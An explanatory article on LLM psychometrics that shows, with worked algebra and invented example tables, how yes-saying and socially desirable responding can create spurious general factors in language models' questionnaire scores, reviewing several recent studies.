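# Response Styles and Spurious General Factors in Language Model Questionnaires

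## General factors, item keying and response styles

Psychologists measure personality, values and attitudes mostly by questionnaire. A person reads a list of short statements, called items, and rates how well each one fits. Researchers now give the same items to large language models and treat the scores as a description of the model. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of this field, specifies that a trait like extraversion, when applied to a model, means a systematic pattern of responses and implies nothing about an inner state.

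Language models' questionnaire scores often differ mainly along one dimension. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores. Such a dimension could arise because the models differ in some broad disposition or because they differ in how they use a rating scale. Telling these explanations apart requires methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement.

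### From a table of answers to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per item. In the invented table below, five models have rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Statements rated this way are called Likert items. The analysis produces the last column and the bottom row.

| | I worry about things | I keep my cool | I finish what I start | I leave a mess | Component score |
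|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | −1.91 |
| Model B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1.57 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Model D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1.27 |
| Model E | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | +2.21 |
| Loading | +0.99 | −0.87 | −0.85 | +0.84 | |

Each pair of columns has a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two move together across models. Worrying correlates at −0.8 with keeping cool and at +0.8 with leaving a mess. The weakest of the six correlations, between finishing things and leaving a mess, is −0.5. A model's answer in one column can therefore be used to guess its other three fairly well.

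Principal component analysis turns that redundancy into a number. The analyst first rescales every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that an item doesn't count for more just because its answers are more spread out. Then comes a search for weights, one per column, that give the weighted sum of the columns the largest possible variance across models. The squared weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis*, the answer is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix $R$:

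$$R\,a = \lambda a$$

Here $a$ is the list of weights and $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the weighted sum. The solution with the largest $\lambda$ is the first component. Four rescaled columns have a total variance of 4, and the largest eigenvalue of the invented table is 3.16, so the first component accounts for 3.16/4, or 79%, of the variance. Four unrelated columns would give 25% each. If $k$ columns all correlate at the same positive strength $r$, the share is

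$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

which means that a dominant first component and a high average correlation are close to being the same fact.

A loading measures how strongly, and in which direction, an item varies with the component. Some authors use the word for the raw weights, but the loadings in the table are correlations between each item and the component, which are easier to read. Their signs are meaningful only relative to one another, because multiplying every weight by −1 leaves the equation true and moves Model A from the bottom to the top. That is why Plisiecki and colleagues report only the size of each questionnaire's correlation with their component.

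A component only summarizes the table. Factor analysis adds the hypothesis that something unobserved (the factor) helps to produce the answers. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write the simplest version as $X = \lambda W + \varepsilon$, where $X$ is the set of answers, $W$ the unobserved trait, $\varepsilon$ everything else that affects the answers, and $\lambda$ now stands for the loadings. Researchers who study language models switch quite freely between the two methods. Plisiecki and colleagues used factor analysis within a questionnaire when complete sets of answers outnumbered the items, and principal components otherwise. When most items or scales load on one dimension and it accounts for a large share of the variance, people call it a general factor, whichever method produced it.

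Jolliffe and Cadima give an example with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounted for 78.8% of the variance and all nine loadings had the same sign, so they interpreted it as overall size. Teeth do differ in size, but the analysis would also have produced an "overall size" component if the teeth had all been the same size and a different assistant had measured each one with a differently stretched ruler. All nine measurements of a tooth would then have been too high or too low together.

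### Keying, scale scores and alpha

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) explains keying with two items from a scale for neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing with it indicates more neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it indicates less. A balanced scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

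Before combining such items, the analyst subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so that a high number always means more of the trait. Model A's 4 on keeping cool becomes 2. The average of 1 and 2 gives Model A a neuroticism score of 1.5, and the same steps give Model E a 4.5. Reverse-scoring matters a great deal for these averages, but it doesn't affect the size of a first component computed from single items, because flipping a column changes the sign of its loading and leaves every eigenvalue unchanged.

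Keying applies to tasks as well as statements. Meyer and colleagues note that in a set of choices between lotteries, the risky option should sometimes be labeled A and sometimes B. A model that consistently chooses the risky option will then switch letters from problem to problem, while a model that consistently chooses the letter B will not.

The usual check on whether a scale's items belong together is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, which *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out, it depends on the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$ after reverse-scoring:

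$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items, even if their average correlation stays the same. Ten items with an average correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, and thirty such items give 0.93, which is higher than the 0.89 from two items that correlate at 0.8. In *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, Tavakol and Dennick (2011) report that researchers accept values from 0.70 to 0.95, and warn that a high alpha does not show that the items measure a single trait. They add that alpha is a property of the scores from a particular sample. A high alpha among thousands of human test-takers therefore does not guarantee a high alpha for a panel of language models.

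A worse problem is that alpha can reach its maximum of 1 even when models ignore the statements. Suppose a scale has only forward-keyed items, and three models answer 2, 3 and 5 throughout, respectively. Every item then has the same column of scores, so every correlation between items is 1, and so is alpha. Alpha and the first component both depend on the correlations between items, and neither shows what caused them.

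### Yes-saying, approved answers, hedges and refusals

*The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* defines a response style broadly, as a systematic tendency to answer items on some basis other than what they are designed to measure. The invented answer sheets below use the same four statements as before.

| Habit | I worry about things | I keep my cool | I finish what I start | I leave a mess |
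|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No-saying | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Desirable responding | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Hedging | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal | no number | no number | 5 | no number |

Yes-saying, or acquiescence, is agreeing with statements regardless of their content, and no-saying is disagreeing with them regardless of their content. The answers on both sheets are contradictory. The yes-sayer, for example, agrees both that it worries a lot and that it keeps cool. Scale scores hide this contradiction. After reverse-scoring, the yes-sayer gets 3.5 on neuroticism, which looks like the score of an ordinary, slightly nervous respondent. Both habits are forms of directional bias, a preference for one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of content. The model that always picks lottery B also has a directional bias, though it isn't agreeing with anything.

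Desirable responding means choosing the answer that society approves of. Someone who does this can answer forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items consistently, just as a respondent who really was calm and tidy would. Meyer and colleagues argue that comparing the two kinds of items therefore counts desirable responding as part of the trait. One way to detect it is to ask about behaviour that hardly anyone could honestly claim. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding includes statements such as "I never cover up my mistakes", which *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* quotes from the inventory's short form.

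Whether desirable responding counts as a response style depends on the definition. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* reserves the term for preferences among rating categories irrespective of content, and treats response sets as a separate class of bias. Desirable responding does not fit this strict definition, because choosing the approved answer requires reading the item. It does fit a broader definition that covers answering on any basis other than what the scale is supposed to measure, such as choosing the approved answers on a neuroticism scale. The broader definition is more convenient for language models, where the practical worry is any habit that shifts scores on many scales at once.

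Hedging is answering at or near the midpoint, or wrapping the answer in qualifications. A single midpoint answer may accurately report a middling position, but midpoint answers across many unrelated topics are harder to interpret that way. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* notes that the distortion is worst for respondents whose true position is far from the middle, which makes sense because their answers have the furthest to move.

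When a model refuses to answer an item, its rating is missing from the data. For example, a model asked about leaving a mess might reply that it has no belongings and give no number. Plisiecki and colleagues treated unusable answers as missing, which is a common choice and probably the least bad one. But the answers may not be missing at random. A model that declines every item about feelings and answers every item about work has in effect taken a different questionnaire from a model that answers both.

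### What counts as a respondent

Each row of questionnaire data from people represents one person, but researchers must choose what a row represents when the data come from language models. Sühr and colleagues found the literature split between treating a model as an individual and treating it as a population from which each prompt samples one member.

Meyer and colleagues took the first route, counting each of their 56 models as one respondent in its default state, with randomness in the output switched off. They argue that this behaviour is the most relevant to actual use, but call the proper unit of analysis an open question. Although 56 respondents is a large sample for this field, it is small for studying individual differences.

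Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 items to 25 models 30 times each, producing 750 completed questionnaires. Because repeated runs of one model are not independent respondents, Contreras weighted the rows so that each model counted once, then repeated the factor analysis on the 25 models' average answers. The five factors were nearly unchanged, and their loadings matched the originals with a congruence of at least 0.990, where 1 means the same pattern. This is good evidence that the factors describe differences between models and that run-to-run noise contributes little.

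Personas are the other source of rows. The researcher tells one model to answer as a particular person, say one who loves to hike, and repeats this with many descriptions. Sühr and colleagues used personas because, without them or some other device such as fixing the first answer in advance, the models' answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at settings that made the output more random. They collected 100 completed questionnaires per condition, and none of their three models reproduced the clean five-factor pattern that the same questionnaire yields in people. Because a single model produces every row in such a table, the variance is between the characters it can portray, and none of it is between models.

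A factor that exists across one kind of row may be absent across another. If each model had its own fixed degree of yes-saying, yes-saying would be a large dimension across models but would not appear across runs of any one model, because it would not vary from run to run. Conversely, personas could produce a strong introvert-to-extravert dimension within a model even if all models gave identical answers by default.

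Something similar happens with people. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, describes a study in which Molenaar and Campbell repeatedly gave individuals a Big Five questionnaire and factor-analysed each person's answers separately. (The Big Five, the standard dimensions of personality, are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.) The analyses found two, three or four factors depending on the person, and the loadings also differed. Lundh also reports data in which fear and avoidance correlated positively across people but negatively over time for a few individuals.

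### A shared disposition or a shared way of answering

The first component in the invented table runs from Model A, which denies worrying and claims to finish what it starts, to Model E, which reports being anxious and messy. The central question is what this component measures, because two explanations would produce the same loadings. A may really be steadier and more orderly than E in how it works. Or A may give the approved answer to everything while E doesn't, in which case the component would be a poor guide to how either model handles a task.

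In humans, scores on the Big Five tend to correlate in the socially desirable direction, with open, hard-working, sociable, friendly and emotionally stable answers going together. The dimension they share is called the general factor of personality. In *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021) estimate that it accounts for 20 to 60% of the variance in the underlying traits, depending on the questionnaire and the sample. Psychologists have long disagreed about its cause. Van der Linden and colleagues favour the view that it reflects social effectiveness or emotional intelligence. Sceptics attribute it to response bias, and experiments show that rewording items in neutral terms does shrink it. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that it never disappears, that it also appears in other people's ratings of a person, and that it correlates with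 supervisors' ratings of job performance and with objectively measured delinquency, which a pure artifact should not do.

That reply depends on a link between giving approved answers and behaving in approved ways. The link is plausible in people, since someone who knows and cares what others approve of may well act on it. Contreras suggests that language models can lack this link, because post-training may shape how a model describes itself without making its behaviour match.

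## How a response style produces a general factor

Two items can correlate even when the traits they measure are unrelated, if models differ in some habit that affects both answers. Simple algebra gives the size of the resulting component and shows why reverse-scoring removes yes-saying from scale scores but not desirable responding.

### An equation for one answer

Meyer and colleagues write an answer as the midpoint of the scale plus a trait, a directional bias and noise. With one more term, for desirable responding, the equation is

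$$x_{ij} = m + k_j t_i + b_i + d_j s_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s answer to item $j$, and $m$ is the midpoint, which is 3 on a 1 to 5 scale. The trait $t_i$ is the model's distance from the midpoint on whatever the item measures. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The directional bias $b_i$ is positive for a yes-sayer and negative for a no-sayer. The desirability weight $d_j$ is positive for socially approved statements and negative for disapproved ones, and $s_i$ measures how far the model leans towards approved answers. The noise $e_{ij}$ is everything else.

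The bias has no item subscript because it shifts every answer the same way. Plieninger and Heck (2018) point out in *A new model for Acquiescence* that models of this kind treat agreeing and disagreeing as opposite poles of a single dimension, an assumption that could be wrong.

Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, describe desirable responding as an interaction between how evaluative an item is and how motivated the rater is to look good. The two are multiplied, so the rater's motivation doesn't affect responses to a neutral item, which has an evaluative weight of 0.

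Researchers can estimate the weights without looking at anyone's answers. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues report in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (2025) that 15 to 20 human raters are enough for very reliable desirability ratings. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of 100 personality statements 30 times on a 1 to 9 scale. Their average ratings correlated at .993, although the two models could share the same errors.

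For example, ignoring noise, a mildly conscientious model with $t = 0.5$ and no response style answers 3.5 to "I finish what I start" (forward-keyed) and 2.5 to "I leave a mess" (reverse-keyed). A yes-saying bias of 1 raises those answers to 4.5 and 3.5. Reverse-scoring turns the second answer into 2.5, so the average is 3.5, the same as without the bias.

If the same model has no bias but $s = 1$, with weights of +1 and −1, it answers 4.5 and 1.5. Reverse-scoring turns the 1.5 into 4.5, so the average is 4.5, one point too high.

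The equation is deliberately simple. It doesn't account for the ends of the scale, where an answer of 5 can't go any higher, and it has no term for habits that stretch or shrink a model's answers. Hedging is one of these habits, so its loading pattern needs separate treatment.

### What two items have in common

The covariance of two items is the average product of their deviations from their own means, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. The midpoint is the same for every model, so it drops out. If the traits, styles and noise are unrelated to one another across models, only what the two answers share contributes:

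$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_l) = k_j k_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(t, t') + \sigma_b^2 + d_j d_l\,\sigma_s^2$$

Items $j$ and $l$ measure traits $t$ and $t'$. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(t, t')$ equals the trait variance $\sigma_t^2$ when both items measure the same trait and 0 when they measure unrelated traits. The two styles have variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$.

The table below gives the four possible cases for raw answers, before reverse-scoring. It assumes that every trait is socially desirable, such as conscientiousness or calmness, so forward-keyed items have a weight of +1 and reverse-keyed items a weight of −1.

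| Pair of items | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Same trait, same keying | $\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_s^2$ |
| Same trait, opposite keying | $-\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_s^2$ |
| Different traits, same keying | $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_s^2$ |
| Different traits, opposite keying | $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_s^2$ |

Directional bias adds the same positive amount to every pair. The trait and desirable responding both change sign with the keying, so they always appear together when the items measure the same trait. Meyer and colleagues base a test for directional bias on the second row. The last two rows contain only the response styles and not the trait, which is how unrelated scales come to correlate.

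Leising and colleagues derive the same products by drawing an arrow from each influence to each judgment. For a pair of judgments, they multiply the strengths of the two arrows from the same influence, once for formal response styles such as yes-saying and once for the rater's attitude towards the person being rated. In a self-report, that attitude is roughly self-esteem. They also list three substantive or semantic reasons why two judgments might correlate: a common cause, an effect of one characteristic on the other, and overlap in meaning, as with "punctual" and "reliable". Here, $\mathrm{Cov}(t, t')$ includes all three, so a non-zero trait covariance doesn't have to mean that two dispositions tend to occur together.

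The product $d_j d_l$ implies that two strongly approved statements should correlate positively, an approved and a disapproved statement should correlate negatively, and two neutral statements should hardly correlate. *Correlations between person-descriptive items are predictable* (2020) reports preregistered tests of this in several human samples. The product predicted the items' correlations in every sample, with an average effect of r = .61 and a range from .36 to .80. The prediction was more accurate for ratings of other people (.71) than for self-ratings (.49).

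The figure for self-ratings is more relevant to questionnaires, and its square implies that it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the correlations. Some of that quarter may not reflect response style, because approved characteristics might really go together in people.

### Five unrelated traits and fifty items

Suppose a questionnaire measures five traits with ten items each, and the traits are unrelated across models. Each trait has a variance of 0.2, the response style has a variance of 0.8, and the noise in each item has a variance of 1.0. Each item then has a variance of 2.0, and the variances of the fifty items add up to 100.

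These proportions are realistic for language models. Style makes up 80% of the systematic variance in the example (0.8 out of 1.0). Meyer and colleagues estimate that directional bias makes up 81 to 90% of the systematic variance across models on a Big Five questionnaire, compared with 9 to 16% across people.

If all fifty items are forward-keyed and the response style is yes-saying, two items for the same trait have a covariance of 1.0 and a correlation of .50, compared with 0.8 and .40 for two items for different traits. The difference between these correlations is the only sign that the questionnaire measures five traits.

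The first component gives all fifty items the same weight. Its variance is

$$1.0 + 10 \times 0.2 + 50 \times 0.8 = 43$$

or 43% of the total. The style variance counts fifty times because all fifty items share it, whereas only ten items share any one trait. The next four components, which carry the differences between traits, account for 3% each.

Averaging the items into scale scores makes the general factor look much stronger. The average of ten items has a variance of 0.2 from the trait, 0.8 from yes-saying and only 0.1 from noise, since independent noise shrinks when it is averaged. Any two scales share the 0.8, so they correlate at 0.8/1.1, or .73. With five scales that all correlate at .73, one component accounts for

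$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.73}{5} \approx 78\%$$

of their variance. An analyst who saw only the five scale scores would probably report a strong general factor of personality, in data where the five traits have nothing to do with one another.

Leising and colleagues warn that adding items together can worsen a validity problem instead of easing it. In the example, adding items makes the measurement more precise, but it mostly measures yes-saying, which accounts for 40% of the variance of one item, 73% of the variance of a ten-item scale and 93% of the variance of the average of all fifty answers. Cronbach's alpha for each scale is still high, at 0.91.

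The strength of the general factor depends heavily on how large the style variance is relative to the trait variance. If the trait variance is 0.8 and the style variance is 0.1, style makes up 11% of the systematic variance, which is within the range that Meyer and colleagues report for humans. The scales then correlate at only .10, and the first component accounts for 28% of their variance, not far above the 20% expected if the five scales were unrelated.

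Other human data also show that yes-saying is usually modest. Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, fitted a yes-saying factor to two Big Five questionnaires in a random sample of German adults. It explained 2.8% of the variance in one and 7.5% in the other. Psychologists can often ignore an effect of that size when they interpret a general factor in people, but ignoring yes-saying would be a serious mistake in a panel of language models with the proportions of the main example.

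### The same traits with balanced scales

Suppose we reverse the keying of five items in each scale and change nothing else. Yes-saying still adds 0.8 to the covariance of every pair of raw answers. The first component still weights all fifty items equally, but each trait now raises five of its items and lowers the other five, so the traits cancel out of it. Its variance only drops from 43 to 41, so balancing the scales changes little at the level of single items.

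After reverse-scoring, yes-saying raises the scores on half the items in each scale and lowers the other half by the same amount, so it cancels out of the scale average. Each scale score then has a variance of 0.3, with 0.2 from the trait and 0.1 from noise. The scales no longer correlate, and each of the five components accounts for 20% of the total variance.

*Acquiescent Responding in Balanced Multidimensional Scales and Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Lorenzo-Seva and Rodríguez-Fornells, 2007) describes this mismatch. Yes-saying can still strongly affect the correlations between the items of a balanced scale, even though psychologists commonly assume that the sum of those items is reasonably free of it. Factor-analysing the items of a well-balanced questionnaire may therefore produce a large general factor, while analysing the scale scores from the same answers produces none.

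Alpha falls from 0.91 to 0.37 because a yes-sayer's reverse-scored answers now contradict its forward-keyed ones, which lowers the average correlation between items. The questionnaire is nevertheless better, since the trait now accounts for 67% of the variance of a scale score, up from 18%. Meyer and colleagues observed the decline in correlation in real data. Across 29 scales and tasks, the average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −.95).

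Many questionnaires are only partly balanced. The amount of yes-saying left in a scale score depends on the difference between the shares of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. With seven forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items per scale, 40% of each model's bias remains in the score. The scales then correlate at .30, and the first component explains 44% of their variance. If one scale had three forward-keyed and seven reverse-keyed items instead, it would correlate at −.30 with the others.

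The cancellation also depends on how the analyst computes the scores. Conventional scoring uses the keying, but Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each item by its loading on the first factor or component of its own questionnaire. This is a sensible way to let the data determine what a questionnaire measures in language models, but it loses the protection of balanced keying. In the balanced example, the largest component within each ten-item scale is yes-saying, so weights taken from it would add the raw answers together and cancel the trait. The resulting scores would correlate at .89 across the five scales, and one component would account for 91% of their variance. Whether anything like this contributed to the 47.1% component that Plisiecki and colleagues found depends on how much yes-saying their models showed.

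### The same traits with desirable responding

Keep the balanced scales and replace yes-saying with desirable responding, again with a variance of 0.8. All five traits are approved ones. The forward-keyed items are then approved statements ("I finish what I start") and the reverse-keyed items are disapproved ones ("I leave a mess"), so $d_j$ equals $k_j$ for every item. The equation simplifies to

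$$x_{ij} = m + k_j\,(t_i + s_i) + e_{ij}$$

Each answer reflects the sum of the trait and the response style, and no change to the keying can separate the two. Reverse-scoring the disapproved items aligns the desirable answers as well as it aligns the trait. The first component explains 43% of the item variance, the scale scores correlate at .73, and one component explains 78% of the variance in those scores. These figures are the same as those for the all-forward questionnaire with yes-saying.

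| Style that differs between models | Keying | First component, 50 items | Correlation between scales | First component, 5 scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying | All forward | 43% | .73 | 78% |
| Yes-saying | Balanced | 41% | 0 | 20% |
| Desirable responding | Balanced | 43% | .73 | 78% |
| None | Either | 5% | 0 | 20% |

These values hold for an unlimited number of models. In a panel of about fifty, chance correlations would raise the 5% and the 20% somewhat.

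Including a disapproved trait does not change the size of the first component. If one of the five scales measures neuroticism, agreeing with its forward-keyed items is the disapproved answer, so the scale correlates at −.73 with the other four and loads negatively on the first component.

If the example involved no response style, but each trait had a variance of 1.0 and the five traits really did correlate at .8, every covariance in the table of answers would be the same as under desirable responding. A shared disposition to be organised, calm and kind would therefore give the same components, loadings and scale correlations as a shared habit of claiming to be so. With yes-saying, the equivalence holds only for questionnaires without reverse-keyed items. D'Urso, Tijmstra and colleagues (2021) note in *Awareness is bliss* that, for such questionnaires, a factor model with a yes-saying factor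 is mathematically equivalent to one with a general factor. Balancing the items therefore makes it possible to distinguish a real general factor from yes-saying, but not from desirable responding.

One way to separate desirable responding from the trait being measured is to write both flattering and unflattering items for each end of the trait. Leising and colleagues describe a study in which Pettersson and colleagues had people rate themselves on 30 sets of four words, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". The first two words describe a forceful person and the last two describe the opposite, but "assertive" and "modest" are compliments while "overbearing" and "submissive" are criticisms. If the general factor reflected a disposition to be forceful, it should have grouped "assertive" with "overbearing". Instead, it grouped words that were similar in approval but opposite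 in meaning, such as "assertive" and "modest".

Pettersson and colleagues thought it unlikely that so many paradoxical pairs could describe one style of behaviour, and preferred to call the factor a response bias. The pairs are strong evidence of such a bias, at least in people's self-descriptions. Scores from such sets are also useful because, once the last two words are reverse-scored, yes-saying and desirable responding cancel out of the total, provided the compliments and criticisms are equally strong.

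### Reading the signs of the loadings

The two styles leave different patterns of signs on the raw answers. Yes-saying loads with the same sign on every item, because it raises agreement with "I keep my cool" as much as with "I worry about things". Aichholzer's model therefore fixes the yes-saying loading at 1 for all items, whatever their keying, and estimates only how much people differ in yes-saying. After reverse-scoring, the loadings are positive on the forward-keyed items and negative on the reverse-keyed ones.

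Desirable responding loads positively on socially desirable statements and negatively on undesirable ones, whichever trait they measure, and close to zero on neutral statements.

In a balanced questionnaire, yes-saying and desirable responding produce loading patterns distinct enough to tell apart. If the style variance in the running example is split evenly, with 0.4 for each style, the items yield two large components. The first explains 23% of the variance, and the signs of its loadings depend on whether the item describes something approved. The second explains 21%, and its loadings all have the same sign. Only the first affects the scale scores, which correlate at .57. If every item is forward-keyed and approved, the two patterns are identical, and the styles merge into one component that no analysis of those answers can split.

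The signs are easy to read only before rotation, the step in which factor analysts recombine the factors so that each item loads mainly on one of them. D'Urso and colleagues simulated 10,000 respondents to a twelve-item questionnaire with two traits and a yes-saying factor. When they applied a standard rotation, the uniform pattern disappeared. Reverse-keyed items for one trait became the main items on the third factor, and reverse-keyed items for the other trait loaded moderately on all three. A researcher who didn't suspect yes-saying could easily have named the third factor as a new trait and discarded the items that loaded on all three.

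The signs of the items on the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found don't perfectly fit either yes-saying or desirable responding. Three psychology students rated statements for social desirability without seeing any model's answers. Across 289 items, these ratings correlated at −.385 with how strongly and in which direction each item moved with the component, so models at its positive end leaned towards the less approved answers. Pure yes-saying would have given every item the same sign, but among the strongest items, statements about emotional overwhelm and friendship at work were positive, while statements about impulsivity and loneliness were negative. Desirable responding alone doesn't explain these signs either, since reporting friendship at work is hardly disapproved of. A correlation of −.385 is what one would expect if social desirability were one of several influences.

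### A habit that every model shares

The covariance formula includes the variances of the styles but not their averages. If every model in the panel adds 0.8 to every answer, then $b_i$ is the same for all of them and $\sigma_b^2$ is zero. The average answer to every item rises by 0.8, and scores on forward-keyed scales rise with it, but the correlations don't change, so this uniform yes-saying produces no general factor.

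A response style can also produce a general factor without changing the average answers. If half the models lean towards agreement by about 0.9 points and the other half lean towards disagreement by the same amount, the average answer to each item is the same as in a panel without any response style, so looking only at averages would not reveal the bias. But the variance of the bias across models is 0.8, and the forward-keyed questionnaire still produces the full 78% component.

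A shared habit of desirable responding also affects average ratings, raising them for approved items and lowering them for disapproved ones. Bäckström and Björklund found that people's average ratings on personality items rise roughly in line with the items' social desirability. A shared habit would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if most people really were fairly decent. In either case, finding that language models on average describe themselves as agreeable and calm does little to explain why some models score higher than others.

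Faking can produce both effects together. In *Modeling Socially Desirable Responding and Its Effects*, Ziegler and Buehner used a control group to isolate the effect of faking on a Big Five questionnaire, and found that it changed both the averages and the covariances. In the equation, a general push towards better answers is enough to change the averages. The simplest explanation for the change in the covariances is that some people fake more than others.

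A few unusual models can create the necessary differences. If 90 models in a panel of 100 have no directional bias and the other 10 push every answer up by two points, the variance of the bias is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2^2 = 0.36$. With the traits and noise of the running example and only forward-keyed items, the scales correlate at .55 and the first component accounts for 64% of their variance, even though 90 of the models have no bias. The size of a general factor therefore depends partly on which models the researchers include, and adding or dropping a few unusual ones can change it considerably.

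In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how concrete or how emotionally arousing a word is, for a total of about 75 million ratings. Their statistical model divides each rating into a part that all models share for that word, a constant offset for each model, a part specific to that model and that word, and noise. The shared part accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. It shifts the average rating of each word but can't contribute to a factor across models. The offset corresponds to $b_i$ and would load with the same sign on every word.

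An average of 16.9% of the variance was specific to the combination of model and word, which Kriegmair and Wulff interpret as genuine individuality that response bias can't explain. This is convincing for a bias that shifts all answers equally, but desirable responding is the product of a weight that varies by item and a tendency that varies by model, so their method would count it as individuality too. This is probably a small problem when models rate how concrete a word is, but it would be a much larger one if researchers applied the method to personality statements, most of which are compliments or criticisms.

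## Yes-saying and no-saying in language models

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave three language models a fifty-item Big Five questionnaire and found that the models often agreed with opposite statements, such as being extraverted and being introverted. To measure this, they took a model's average answer to the forward-keyed items and subtracted its average on the reverse-keyed items after reverse-scoring:

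$$a_i = \bar{x}_{i,\text{forward}} - (6 - \bar{x}_{i,\text{reverse}})$$

They call this the agree bias. A consistent respondent scores close to 0, because both halves of the questionnaire give it about the same trait scores. A program that answers 5 to everything scores 5 − 1 = 4. In the response equation, the traits roughly cancel and leave $2b_i$, twice the directional bias.

GPT-4 scored 0.6 for yes-saying, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, so yes-saying raised a typical answer by about 0.3 points in GPT-4 and 0.75 points in the other two. Among 1,015,342 people who filled in the same questionnaire online, the average score was close to zero and scores as high as 1.5 were rare (p < 0.005). GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of these people, which is high but not abnormal.

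Sühr and colleagues suggested that training might explain why all three models leaned towards agreement. Developers had tuned the models on human ratings of their replies, and raters may prefer a model that agrees with them. This explanation was reasonable given only three models, but it fits results from larger sets of models less well.

The persona experiment showed a second problem, in the component loadings. On the BFI-2, a sixty-item Big Five inventory, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for the same trait should load on one component with opposite signs. Across 100 personas, GPT-4's loadings showed this separation only to a limited extent, and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 didn't show it at all. Yes-saying can't explain this if it was the same for every persona, because loadings depend on differences between personas. Either the amount of yes-saying varied, or the personas changed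 the traits too little to outweigh other influences on the answers. The loadings are weaker evidence than the agree bias because Sühr and colleagues rotated their components, which can hide a yes-saying pattern.

With an added factor for yes-saying, the BFI-2's statistical model fits human answers acceptably or nearly so. Sühr and colleagues tried the same model on the language models' answers, and the estimation failed to converge in every condition.

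### The correlation between forward and reverse averages

The agree bias describes one model at a time. A general factor depends on differences between models, so Meyer and colleagues looked for a test that compares the variance of the bias with the variance of the trait. They calculate two averages for each model, one over the forward-keyed items of a scale and one over the reverse-keyed items, both from raw answers. Leaving out noise and desirable responding, the response equation gives

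$$\bar{x}_{i,\text{forward}} = m + t_i + b_i \qquad\qquad \bar{x}_{i,\text{reverse}} = m - t_i + b_i$$

Multiplying the two averages' distances from the midpoint, $b_i + t_i$ and $b_i - t_i$, gives $b_i^2 - t_i^2$, so across models

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{x}_{\text{forward}}, \bar{x}_{\text{reverse}}) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_t^2$$

A positive covariance means models differ more in directional bias than in the trait, and a negative one means they differ more in the trait. This holds even if yes-sayers also tend to be high on the trait, because the terms containing both $t$ and $b$ cancel.

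Turning the covariance into a percentage does require the trait and the bias to be unrelated. Each average then has a variance of $\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2$, the correlation $\rho$ between the two averages is the difference of the variances divided by their sum, and the share of systematic variance that comes from the bias is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation of −1 gives a bias share of 0%, a correlation of 0 gives 50%, and a correlation of +1 gives 100%. Noise in the averages pulls the share towards 50%, but this has little effect here because each average covers at least 24 items.

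Meyer and colleagues applied the test to the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five inventory with 60 items per trait, of which 40 to 60% are reverse-keyed. They gave each of the 56 models every item in a fresh conversation, with the same wording that people see. The human answers came from an existing archive of 20,993 respondents. The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse averages for each trait.

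| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

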